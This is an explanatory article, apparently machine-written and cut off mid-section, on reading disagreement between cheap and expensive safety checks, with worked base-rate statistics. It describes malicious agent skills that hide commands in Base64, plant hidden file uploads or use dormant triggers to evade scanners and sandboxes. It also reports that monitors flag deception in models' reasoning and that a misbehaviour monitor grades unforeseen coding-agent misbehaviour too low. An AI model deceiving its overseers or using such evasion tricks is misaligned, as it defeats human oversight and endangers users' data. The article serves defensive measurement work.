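# Disagreement between cheap and expensive safety checks as a signal

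## What are cheap and deep safety checks, and how can they disagree?

Safety screening sorts large numbers of items, such as uploaded videos, software packages or an AI model's replies, into those that may do harm and those that probably will not. Examining every item closely costs too much, so organisations run a cheap check on all or nearly all items and a deep check on a few. A *cheap check* is a fast, low-cost automated test, such as a pattern match, a small classifier (a program trained to sort items into categories) or an automated grader. A *deep check* takes longer, costs more and usually draws on more information. Examples are expert review and running suspect software in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage.

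A check *flags* an item when it marks the item as possibly harmful. Someone must then investigate whether the item is harmful. Items that the cheap check does not flag are called *cleared items*, a slightly misleading name because they may still be harmful.

The two checks can give different results for the same item. One disagreement may be an accident, but hundreds of the same kind, such as a scanner repeatedly flagging a class of harmless tools or missing a type of scam, point to a cause in the checks, the items or the people who made the items.

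### An example from each field

In content moderation, the cheap check is typically a classifier and the deep check is a person. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes the usual process. Software first compares each upload with databases of known forbidden material and blocks any match. Everything else goes public, typically within seconds. AI classifiers and user complaints then flag possible violations, which human moderators review unless the platform removes them automatically. The Oversight Board hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, and its *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* also describes classifiers sorting posts into those that stay up, come down or go to a human.

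AI developers face the same problem with their own models' output. A safety test can produce thousands of replies, far more than people can read, so a second language model, the "judge", labels each reply safe or unsafe. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks, used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as its judge. It then compared the judge's labels with a human annotator's on 855 pairs of replies, each with one reply written without memory and one written with it.

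Security scanning of agent skills is a third case. An *agent skill* is a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that adds an ability to an AI agent such as a coding assistant. It runs with the user's privileges, so a malicious one can steal passwords. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries. Their cheap check searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to read the free-text instructions, and flagged 4,287 skills. For the deep check, they ran each flagged skill in a sandbox baited with fake credentials and recorded what it did. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 skills that had done something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious. The team labeled the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern "likely benign" and never ran them in the sandbox.

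### Cost is relative

The same tool can be the cheap check in one organisation and the deep check in another. For example, a language model is slower and more expensive than a keyword filter but faster and cheaper than a human expert.

A language model can be the deep check in one system and the cheap check in another, as two studies of video moderation show. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at TikTok in which a lightweight "router" compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples and drops 97.5% of the traffic. A language model that can also process images then examines the rest. This is a *cascade*, a sequence in which an earlier, cheaper check decides which items reach a later, costlier one. It cut computing costs to 1.5% of what running the language model on every video would cost. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues,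 2025) compares six models of the same general kind with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos. The reviewers cost $974, or about 65 cents a video, while the models cost between $25 and $459 each for the whole set. On F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, the best models reached 0.91 and the reviewers 0.98. The study comes from Zefr, a company that sells this kind of screening. Its models are now old, so the accuracy gap may well have narrowed, but the more useful finding here is that all six cost less than the reviewers, which makes them the cheap check.

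OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a single system with several levels of checks. A fast classifier first picks out conversations that touch on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. A "safety reasoner", a language model trained for the purpose, then compares the monitored model's response with a list of threats and can block it. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may go on to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, human review. The safety reasoner is therefore a deep check compared with the classifier, but a cheap one compared with human review.

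A deep check is usually better informed than a cheap one, but a higher price does not guarantee a better verdict. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 automated filters, some built for safety screening and others general-purpose language models. On ordinary harmful content, the best of each kind detected about the same share, 93–96%, and the specialised filters ran about five times faster. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, the general-purpose models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets, but the closed frontier models among them cost 10 to 100 times as much.

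### The two-by-two table

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. Its cheap check flags 80% of the harmful items and leaves 95% of the harmless ones alone. It therefore flags 80 harmful items and 495 harmless ones (5% of 9,900), and it clears 20 harmful items along with 9,405 harmless ones. Suppose also, for now, that the deep check is always right, and that the platform could afford to run it on everything. Sorting the items by both verdicts gives four groups:

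| | Deep check: harmful | Deep check: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheap check flags** | *a* = 80 | *b* = 495 | 575 |
| **Cheap check clears** | *c* = 20 | *d* = 9,405 | 9,425 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | *N* = 10,000 |

The checks agree on groups *a* and *d*. Group *b* contains the false alarms and group *c* the misses. The table below lists five measures calculated from these four counts. Its last column gives their values for the judge in *Remembering More, Risking More*, on the 855 replies written without memory, where *a* = 79, *b* = 35, *c* = 4 and *d* = 737.

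| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Platform example | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all items that are harmful | (*a* + *c*) / *N* | 1% | 9.7% |
| Flagged share | share of all items that the check flags | (*a* + *b*) / *N* | 5.75% | 13.3% |
| Sensitivity | share of harmful items that the check flags | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | 80% | 95.2% |
| Specificity | share of harmless items that the check does not flag | *d* / (*b* + *d*) | 95% | 95.5% |
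| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 13.9% | 69.3% |

Papers on machine learning usually call sensitivity "recall", and many report the false-positive rate, which is 100% minus the specificity. Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because both have *a* as the numerator. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that were flagged, while precision is the share of flagged items that were harmful. The two columns of results show how much they can differ. Precision is 14% in one column and 69% in the other, although specificity is about the same in both, mostly because harmful items are about ten times as common among the judged replies.

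The flagged share also differs from the base rate, though people often report it as the base rate. On the example platform, they would report almost 6% when the base rate is 1%. Anyone who knows the check's sensitivity and specificity can correct for this.

A tool's sensitivity and specificity can change with the material it checks. When the same judge graded the replies that the agents wrote with memory, it flagged 112 safe ones, up from 35, and its specificity fell from 95% to 83%. The platform's figures also aren't typical of every field, and a specificity of 95% is high compared with some scanners for agent skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested several of these scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. Cisco's scanner flagged 73 of the malicious skills but also 33 of the benign ones, which gives it a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 45%. Another tool, OSS-Detect-Backdoor,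 wrongly flagged only 17 benign skills but caught just 26 of the malicious ones.

All these measures need a *reference standard*, the judgement that counts as correct when someone scores a check. The platform example assumes that the deep check is always right. Real reference standards are less reliable, and some are themselves automated. For example, OpenAI scored the filters around ChatGPT Images 2.0 by using the consensus of ten judgements from an automated grader to decide whether an image was a violation.

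### Where the disagreements fall

The platform's two checks disagree on 515 items. In 495 of these cases (96%), the cheap check is oversensitive and raises a false alarm. In the other 20, it misses items that go on to do harm. The total alone doesn't distinguish the false alarms from the misses.

They are also the ones the platform is least likely to find. Few organisations have the resources to run a deep check on 10,000 items, so most review only what the cheap check has flagged, which here is 575 items. Reviewers would confirm 80, dismiss 495 and never see the other 20 harmful items. The platform's records would then contain no evidence of missed items, so sensitivity calculated from them would be 100%.

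Published evaluations can have the same gap. Wang and colleagues tested TikTok's language model on 50,000 videos drawn at random from those the router had passed to it. This is a reasonable way to score the language model, but it can't show what the router wrongly dropped, and they list the router's missed detections among the system's limitations. Finding these misses requires a *random audit*, in which reviewers run the deep check on items, including cleared ones, drawn at random with known probabilities. On the example platform, about one in 470 cleared items is harmful.

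### Six causes of systematic disagreement

Any imperfect check makes some scattered errors. When the two checks repeatedly disagree on the same kind of item, there are at least six possible causes. Several can operate at once, and distinguishing them requires further tests, not just a count of disagreements.

Many cheap checks produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the check flags an item. Even when the scores rank items well, a *badly placed threshold* causes many false alarms if it is too low and many misses if it is too high. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, a commentary on tools that detect child abuse imagery, argues that safety teams set thresholds incorrectly when vendors withhold the tools' error rates.

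Sometimes the two checks disagree because they look for different problems, and both verdicts are right. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from the ClawHub registry and found that the evidence behind malicious verdicts came mainly from code bundled with the skills. One of the scanners, SkillSpector, looks for risky instructions to the agent, so most of that evidence lay outside its scope.

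*Missing context* makes innocent things look suspicious. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) examined 2,887 cases in which a scanner had flagged a skill without considering the software project around it. When they included the project in their analysis, 15 cases still looked suspicious. Two of the models that Levi and colleagues tested classified a video titled "grass dealer" as drug content, although it was about a lawn-care company.

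A *blind spot* is a kind of harm that the check handles badly at any threshold. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language-model judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit material such as violence. The paper measured how consistent the judges' verdicts were and had no reference standard to check them against, so it is more direct evidence that the judges are unreliable than that they miss harms.

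In *deliberate evasion*, someone who knows or guesses what the cheap check looks for shapes the item to pass, whereas a blind spot can be unintentional. Liu and colleagues found skills whose authors had disguised commands in Base64, which hides them from a search for telltale strings. They also found a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill with three added lines that triggered a hidden upload of the user's files.

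Finally, there may be an *error in the deep check*. The sandbox that Liu and colleagues used stopped each run after 60 seconds. When two researchers reread 413 of the flagged skills that it had not confirmed as malicious, they found that 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not fired in that time. Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the study by Levi and colleagues, a professional reviewer passed a video about a fictional serial killer that all six models had correctly classified under death and injury, and a senior colleague overruled the decision.

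## What share of flagged items is really harmful when harm is rare?

The example platform's check has a precision of only 13.9%, even though it catches 80% of harmful items and wrongly flags only 5% of harmless ones. Harmless items outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags.

Bayes' rule, a theorem for working back from a piece of evidence to its likely cause, turns this into a formula. Let *p* be the base rate. Harmful items that the check flags make up *p* × sensitivity of all items, and harmless items that it flags make up (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity). Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

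precision = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

For the platform this gives 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or 13.9%. The denominator, 0.0575, is the flagged share.

The same rule is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, so a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 16:99. The flag is strong evidence, but harm is so rare that most flagged items are still harmless. The table shows the same check on 10,000 items at four base rates.

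| Base rate | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Flagged share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 42.5% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 12.5% | 64.0% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 5.75% | 13.9% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 5.1% | 1.6% |

Harm falls tenfold between the last two rows, but the flagged share falls only from 5.75% to 5.1%. Someone who watched only the flagged share would barely notice the drop in harm.

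Test sets often look like the first row, with similar numbers of harmful and harmless items, because a random sample of real items would contain too few harmful ones to measure sensitivity. On such a set this check would have a precision of 94%, compared with 14% on the platform. Sensitivity and specificity can carry over from a test set to real use if the items are alike. Precision and F1, which averages precision with sensitivity, don't carry over because they also depend on the share of items that are harmful. Cisco's skill scanner, for example, had a precision of 69% in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, where more than half of the test skills were malicious. With the same error rates, its precision would be less than 2% in a registry where 1% of skills were malicious.

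### How many false alarms people will put up with

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such cases by intuition, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked out what this means for software that detects computer intrusions. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day and counted every ten records as one event, so 2 events in 100,000 were intrusions.

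Even a detector that caught every intrusion would then need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 (a specificity of 99.999%) for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting its sensitivity to 70% lowers precision only to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead lowers precision to 2% and gives the site's one security officer 100 false alarms a day. With the example platform's specificity of 95%, the officer would get 5,000 a day.

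Axelsson chose these frequencies himself and called them subjective. A longer version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the target with published test results. Detectors that flag anything unusual had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best detector in a trial for DARPA, the American military research agency, came close to the target, but on simulated traffic. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of control rooms, such as those in power stations and paper mills, suggested to him that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts are false.

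The volunteers who run PyPI, the main public registry of Python software, faced this problem. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two people from the registry's maintainer community and one academic researcher for *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, which appeared the next year as *Bad Snakes*. The sample is tiny, but fewer than ten people worked on malware scanning at PyPI. The registry received about 20,000 new releases a week and its administrators removed about 20 malicious packages, so the known base rate was near 0.1%.

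The administrators considered even a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, or two false alarms a week, too high. An administrator would spend only about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, and the 20 genuine cases, at a minute each, already filled that time.

Existing scanners fell far short of this. Vu and colleagues ran three of them on 168 known malicious packages and 2,416 that they presumed benign. PyPI's own checks raised the fewest alerts when limited to the script that runs on installation. They flagged 58.9% of the malicious packages and 14.9% of randomly chosen benign ones. At those rates, a week's releases would produce about 12 correct alerts and nearly 3,000 false ones, or some 50 hours of review. When the scanners read every Python file, all three flagged popular benign packages more often than malicious ones, because popular packages contain far more code that might match a suspicious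 pattern. In that comparison, an alert was, if anything, slight evidence that a package was benign. Requiring several alerts before flagging a package didn't solve the problem, because it also reduced detections.

PyPI had switched off its checks by then and relied on security companies and independent researchers, who scanned the registry, filtered out the false alarms themselves and reported the rest in return for publicity. Vu and colleagues suggest that such a researcher may accept a false-alarm rate of 15%. PyPI's administrators didn't mind missing some malware, because they mainly wanted to remove frequent, low-effort attacks and thought a skilled attacker would get past any scanner.

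### Working back from flags to the base rate

If nobody has reviewed the flags, can the flagged share still reveal how common harm is? Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction:

base rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

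The formula comes from writing the flagged share as the sum of correct flags and false alarms, as in Bayes' rule, and solving for the base rate. The numerator is the flagged share minus the share that the check would flag if every item were harmless. The denominator is how many percentage points the flagged share rises for each percentage-point rise in the base rate. For the platform, (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75, which gives the correct base rate of 1%.

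A small error in the specificity can badly distort the estimated base rate. If the platform believes the specificity is 96%, the formula gives a base rate of 2.3%. If it believes the specificity is 94%, the formula gives −0.3%, which is impossible. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. A guess of 70% gives a base rate of 1.2%, and a guess of 90% gives 0.9%.

The check flags 5.75% of items but would flag 5% even if none were harmful, so the estimated share of harmful items depends on a difference of only 0.75 percentage points. An error of one point in the check's specificity moves that estimate by about 1.3 points. This hardly matters when 30% of items are harmful, but when 1% are, it can reduce the estimate to zero or more than double it.

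Measuring specificity this precisely requires many items known to be harmless. With 1,000 of them, the platform could estimate its check's specificity to within about 1.4 percentage points, a range that includes both of the wrong guesses above. To estimate the base rate to within half a point, it would need about 13,000 harmless items, which is more than it has.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives a small medical example of how uncertain a corrected rate can be. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom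 had tested positive. The corrected figure would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

A negative result means the assumed error rates can't be right for these items. The formula gives a possible base rate only when the flagged share lies between 1 − specificity and the sensitivity, as a statistics guide from the Bristol Vaccine Centre also notes. Edwards and colleagues think the biggest obstacle to using the correction is the lack of suitable information on sensitivity and specificity, which have to hold for the population under study. When a check barely separates harmful from harmless items, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in these rates cause large errors in the estimate. One of the Python scanners, Bandit4Mal, flagged 90.5% of malicious packages and 84.6% of random benign ones when it read every file. At those rates, a one-point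 error in specificity would shift the estimated base rate by about 17 points.

Reviewing some of the flags avoids most of this difficulty, because the base rate also equals flagged share × precision / sensitivity, which doesn't involve specificity. Suppose reviewers run the deep check on 200 of the 575 flags, drawn at random, and find that 28 are harmful. The estimate is 5.75% × 14% / 80% = 1.0%, give or take about a third of a point. Reviewing 200 flagged items therefore narrows the estimate more than testing thousands of harmless ones. The reviewers still need to know the sensitivity, which they can't estimate from flagged items alone.

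### The rates that AI developers publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their chats in a given week. It also estimated that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. City AM's *ChatGPT*, a newspaper article, converted the first figure to roughly 560,000 people a week.

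OpenAI gave no sensitivity or specificity for its detector. It did warn that small differences in measurement could have a significant effect on the numbers, and a footnote compared the task to testing for a rare disease. The post doesn't say whether the figures allow for false alarms. Suppose that 0.07% is simply the flagged share. The detector's specificity must then be at least about 99.93%, or false alarms alone would exceed the total. If its sensitivity is 80%, which is a guess, the true figure depends on where above that floor the specificity lies:

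| Specificity | Corrected share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 99.93% | about 0% | almost none |
| 99.95% | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 100% | 0.088% | 700,000 |

The detector marked about one user in 1,400, but this figure is much weaker evidence of how many people were in crisis. Specificities this high are also hard to establish when experts disagree. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in serious mental-health situations agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. They were judging replies, not users, but judging a user's state of mind is unlikely to be much easier.

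The share also depends on whether we count users or messages, a problem Axelsson raised for log records. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Someone who sends 50 messages a week gives a message-level detector 50 chances to make a mistake. If those mistakes were independent, a detector with a specificity of 99.99% per message would still wrongly flag 0.5% of such users each week.

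OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is more useful because it reports error rates. An automated monitor read two models' written reasoning on conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, the older model, and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. AEI, an American think tank, described o3 as having "deceptive reasoning in about 4.8 percent of responses", which treats the flagged share as the base rate of deception.

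OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its sensitivity at 84%. If both held in real use, the false alarms and misses would almost cancel out, and the true rates would be 4.6% and 2.0%. But OpenAI measured them on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, and didn't state the mix. Had half of that set been deceptive, the two figures would mean that the monitor flags about 20% of honest responses. It flagged fewer than 5% of all responses in the representative conversations, so either the set contained far less deception than that or the monitor behaves differently on real traffic. If its error rates are the same in both places, deceptive conversations made up less than 10% of the set. These are the corrected rates for three possible mixes:

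| Deceptive share of the test set | Honest responses flagged | o3, corrected | gpt-5-thinking, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 9% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

The deception rate for gpt-5-thinking could vary more than tenfold, but the gap between its rate and o3's stays close to 3.3 percentage points in every row. This is because subtracting one flagged share from the other removes the false alarms that both contain. The evidence that gpt-5-thinking deceives less often than o3 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for either rate, as long as the monitor makes mistakes equally often on the two models.

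A check can raise false alarms more often for one model than for another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4 Thinking, but OpenAI suspected that its software for removing personal details was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other.

In the same card, OpenAI gives pre-release estimates of how often GPT-5.5 would produce forbidden content. OpenAI took recent conversations with the older model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns would be marked as potentially breaking the harassment policy, before any other safeguards acted. The previous card's estimate for GPT-5.4 Thinking was about 0.047%, based on conversations from a different period. One extra false alarm in every 10,000 turns would account for the difference.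 OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's paper on this method, describes checking the forecasts by running the same measurements on real traffic after release. This check can show whether the simulated conversations resemble real ones, but it can't reveal a labelling error that affects both sets, because the same labeller judges them. OpenAI considers traditional targeted tests better for severe harms that are very rare.

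OpenAI uses a monitor to grade misbehaviour from 0 to 4 when its own staff use coding agents. It reported a severity-3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, and no cases at severity 4. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts graded 3 or 4, so they can catch false alarms at those grades, but serious cases graded too low get less attention. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled severity 3, the monitor's sensitivity was 97.6%. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, one at a time, to imitate misbehaviour that nobody had foreseen. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity-3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. The true rate of unforeseen misbehaviour could therefore be more than double the reported rate. OpenAI says it is developing further stages of monitoring to pick out unusual cases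 graded 1 or 2.

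## Why do published shares of malicious agent skills range from 0.16% to 46.8%?

The instructions in an agent skill sit in a text file called SKILL.md. An agent keeps a short description of each installed skill and loads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and other developers soon adopted it. One marketplace, skills.sh, listed more than 1.3 million skills by 18 October 2026, as Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Skill or Threat?*

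Estimates from 2026 of the share of agent skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to 46.8%, a nearly 300-fold difference, and one team's count is lower still. Most of the gap arises because some figures are counts of flags, while others are counts of skills that people examined and judged malicious. Different definitions, units and denominators can also change a figure several-fold.

The table below collects the main figures. Holzbauer and colleagues gathered the marketplaces' own scan results. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk scanned nearly 4,000 skills for *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). Two academic teams scanned far more and reviewed flagged skills by hand, in *MALSKILLS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026).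 *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored skills using only the text of their SKILL.md files.

| Share | Population | What the figure counts | Check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.8% | skills on ClawHub | reported as suspicious | marketplace's scanners | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| 36.8% | 3,984 skills, almost all from ClawHub | any security flaw | automated scan | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| 23% | skills on skills.sh | reported as suspicious | marketplace's scanners | Holzbauer and colleagues |
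| 13.4% | the same 3,984 skills | a critical flaw | automated scan | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| 6% | skills on SkillsDirectory | reported as suspicious | marketplace's scanner | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| 4.4% | 98,380 skills from two registries | a suspicious pattern | automated scan | Liu and colleagues |
| 1.9% | the same 3,984 skills | confirmed malicious | human review of some flags | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
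| 1.75% | 138,133 skills | a risk score above a threshold | automated scan of text only | *SkillsMetric* |
| 0.52% | 2,887 flagged skills, each paired with its project | still suspicious in context | language model reading part of the project | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| 0.27% | 150,108 skills from seven registries | confirmed malicious | human review of all 620 flags | Wang, He and colleagues |
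| 0.16% | 98,380 skills from two registries | confirmed malicious | sandbox, then human review | Liu and colleagues |
| 0.10% | 134,934 skills from three marketplaces | confirmed malicious | human review of 359 flags | Etteib and colleagues |

Flagged shares of whole collections run from 1.75% to 46.8%. Shares that people confirmed run from 0.10% to 1.9%.

### Differences between marketplaces and between scanners

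Figures for ClawHub, the skill registry for an agent called OpenClaw, span the whole range. ClawHub's own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills as suspicious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 1.9% as malicious, Wang, He and colleagues confirmed 230 of 37,858 (0.61%), and Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 of 30,228 (0.16%). Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an early Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed carried malicious payloads. These teams studied a fast-growing registry weeks or months apart, but changes in the actual amount of malware are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

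Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same two tools on both ClawHub and skills.sh, which helps separate the effect of the marketplace from the effect of the scanner. Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh. The language model GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% and 27.3%. The marketplaces' own scanners differed far more. ClawHub's two flagged 36% and 42%, while the three on skills.sh flagged between 4% and 14%. ClawHub's skills may look riskier partly because 44% of them include scripts, compared with 12–16% elsewhere. Even so, more than half of the gap between 46.8% and 23% seems to come from the choice of scanners.

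The two marketplaces differ much more in confirmed malware than in flagged skills. Using the same tool and definition for both, Wang, He and colleagues confirmed 0.61% of ClawHub's skills as malicious but only 7 of 30,789 (0.02%) on skills.sh. The confirmed share was about 27 times higher on ClawHub, while the share that Cisco's scanner flagged was only 1.2 times higher. The comparison is rough because the two teams took their snapshots separately, but it fits the arithmetic of rare harms, in which the flagged share barely changes when the amount of harm does.

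The rule for combining scanners matters as much as the choice of scanner. Five scanners had each examined the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. Holzbauer and colleagues counted how many scanners flagged each skill, and from their counts one can work out the flagged share under five different rules:

| Rule for calling a skill suspicious | Skills | Share of 27,111 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one scanner flags it | 8,402 | 31.0% |
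| at least two | 2,370 | 8.7% |
| at least three | 741 | 2.7% |
| at least four | 201 | 0.7% |
| all five | 33 | 0.12% |

The share varies about 250-fold across the rows, even though every row uses the same skills and scanners. Of the 8,402 flagged skills, 6,032 had a flag from only one scanner. The percentage overlap between two scanners also depends on which scanner's flagged skills are the denominator. The skills flagged by both GPT-5.3 and Cisco's scanner made up 33% of those Cisco's scanner flagged but only 10% of those GPT-5.3 flagged, because GPT-5.3 flagged many more.

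The 23% reported for skills.sh may contain a similar artefact. Its three scanners raised 14,274 flags on about 62,200 skills, which is 23%, but this total counts a skill two or three times if several scanners flagged it. Counting each skill once gives 12,004 flagged skills, or 19.3%.

### What counts as malicious

VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service that ClawHub uses, divides dangerous skills into two groups. Many have poor security practices, such as passwords written into the code or excessive permissions. Others pose as legitimate tools to steal data or install malware. A scanner that looks for both groups will flag far more skills than one that looks only for deliberate attacks, but both scanners may report their results as the share of "dangerous" skills.

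Reports of Snyk's figures have confused these categories. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found at least one security flaw in 1,467 skills and a critical one in 534, and they confirmed 76 skills as malicious. Their less serious categories include any skill that reads web pages or can handle money, as many honest skills do. Snyk (2026) announced the study with a headline about "1467 Malicious Payloads", 19 times the confirmed number. The headline also put prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions that hijack an agent, at 36%, whereas the technical report gives 2.6% for ClawHub. Wang, He and colleagues repeated the figure of 1,467 "malicious payloads" in their introduction. A later write-up by the Snyk team, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, gives the confirmed figure of 76.

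The 76 confirmed malicious skills are a minimum, because the team did not have time to review every flagged skill. If every critical flag were correct, the share would be 13.4%. The team reported that its critical detectors raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, and popular skills may not resemble the rest. The detectors also caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but this is weak evidence of sensitivity because the team had found those skills by reviewing what the detectors flagged.

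Two scanners can detect the same behaviour but classify it differently. Gao and colleagues describe a skill that sends voice messages and passes an access token to a script on the command line. Snyk's scanner rated this a high-severity risk and recommended blocking the skill. SkillSpector reported a medium-severity concern about missing user warnings but still approved the skill. Two other scanners approved it without reporting the token. Of these four scanners, only Snyk's would add the skill to a survey's count.

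Security tools are a recurring problem because a program for testing defences looks much like an attack. The skills that scored highest in *SkillsMetric* were mostly legitimate security tools. The paper still calls its 1.75% figure a lower bound on risky content, because the scan ignored scripts, where malicious code usually sits. As an estimate of malicious skills, the figure could be too low or too high, because it misses malicious scripts and includes legitimate security tools.

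Etteib and colleagues put offensive and dual-use tools in their own category. Their system uses a small model to pick the five passages of a skill most likely to steer an agent, and a larger model then judges those passages. Two reviewers read 359 flagged skills in full. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive or dual-use tools and 27 as false alarms, and left 121 in dispute. The reported precision of 83% is 131 out of 158, which leaves out the dual-use tools and the disputed cases. If all 359 flagged skills are counted, precision is 36%, or 70% if every disputed skill was malicious.

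These decisions have less effect on the share of malicious skills. It rises from 0.10% to 0.19% if all the disputed skills are counted as malicious, and to 0.25% if the dual-use tools are too. The choice of labels therefore greatly affects how the detector is judged but explains little of the gap between 0.10% and 46.8%.

### What the 0.52% measures

The 0.52% figure has a different denominator from the 46.8% in the same abstract, so it isn't a corrected version of it. Holzbauer and colleagues started with 8,153 pairs, each a skill and the GitHub project that contained it, in which both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had rated the skill as high-risk. They drew 3,000 pairs at random and were able to download 2,887. A language model then read up to 200 lines of the skill and the project's introductory file, plus up to 100 lines from each of three other files. Fifteen of the 2,887 pairs, or 0.52%,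 remained suspicious.

The 0.52% is therefore a share of skills that two tools had already flagged. If the same rate held for all 8,153 pairs, about 42 would remain suspicious, out of the 238,180 skills that the team collected. But that estimate would miss any malicious skill that only one tool or neither tool flagged. The step also excluded ClawHub, the source of the 46.8%, because ClawHub hosts skills itself, so there was no surrounding GitHub project to read.

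The definition also changed. A pair counted among the 15 if the skill fitted its project, the project looked suspicious, and the project was not a security tool. A malicious skill hidden in an honest project might not meet these criteria. The team also scored every pair on how well the project supported the skill and how mature the project was, and 121 pairs (4.2%) scored poorly. Treating these as unresolved would raise the suspicious share to between 4.2% and 4.7%.

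Two researchers checked the method by inspecting 20 flagged projects, of which 18 were still online. They judged all 18 benign. If 15% of flagged projects were malicious, a sample of 18 would contain no malicious projects about one time in 20. The inspection is therefore good evidence that most of these flags were false alarms, but it can't distinguish a malicious share of 0.5% from one of 10%. The team estimated that running the model check would cost about one cent per pair, or roughly $80 for all 8,153, but having people inspect more projects would have done more to settle the question.

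### How far the 0.16% could move

The 0.16% comes from a search by Liu and colleagues that narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287, then 762, and finally 157. That share depends on what one assumes about the skills dropped at each step.

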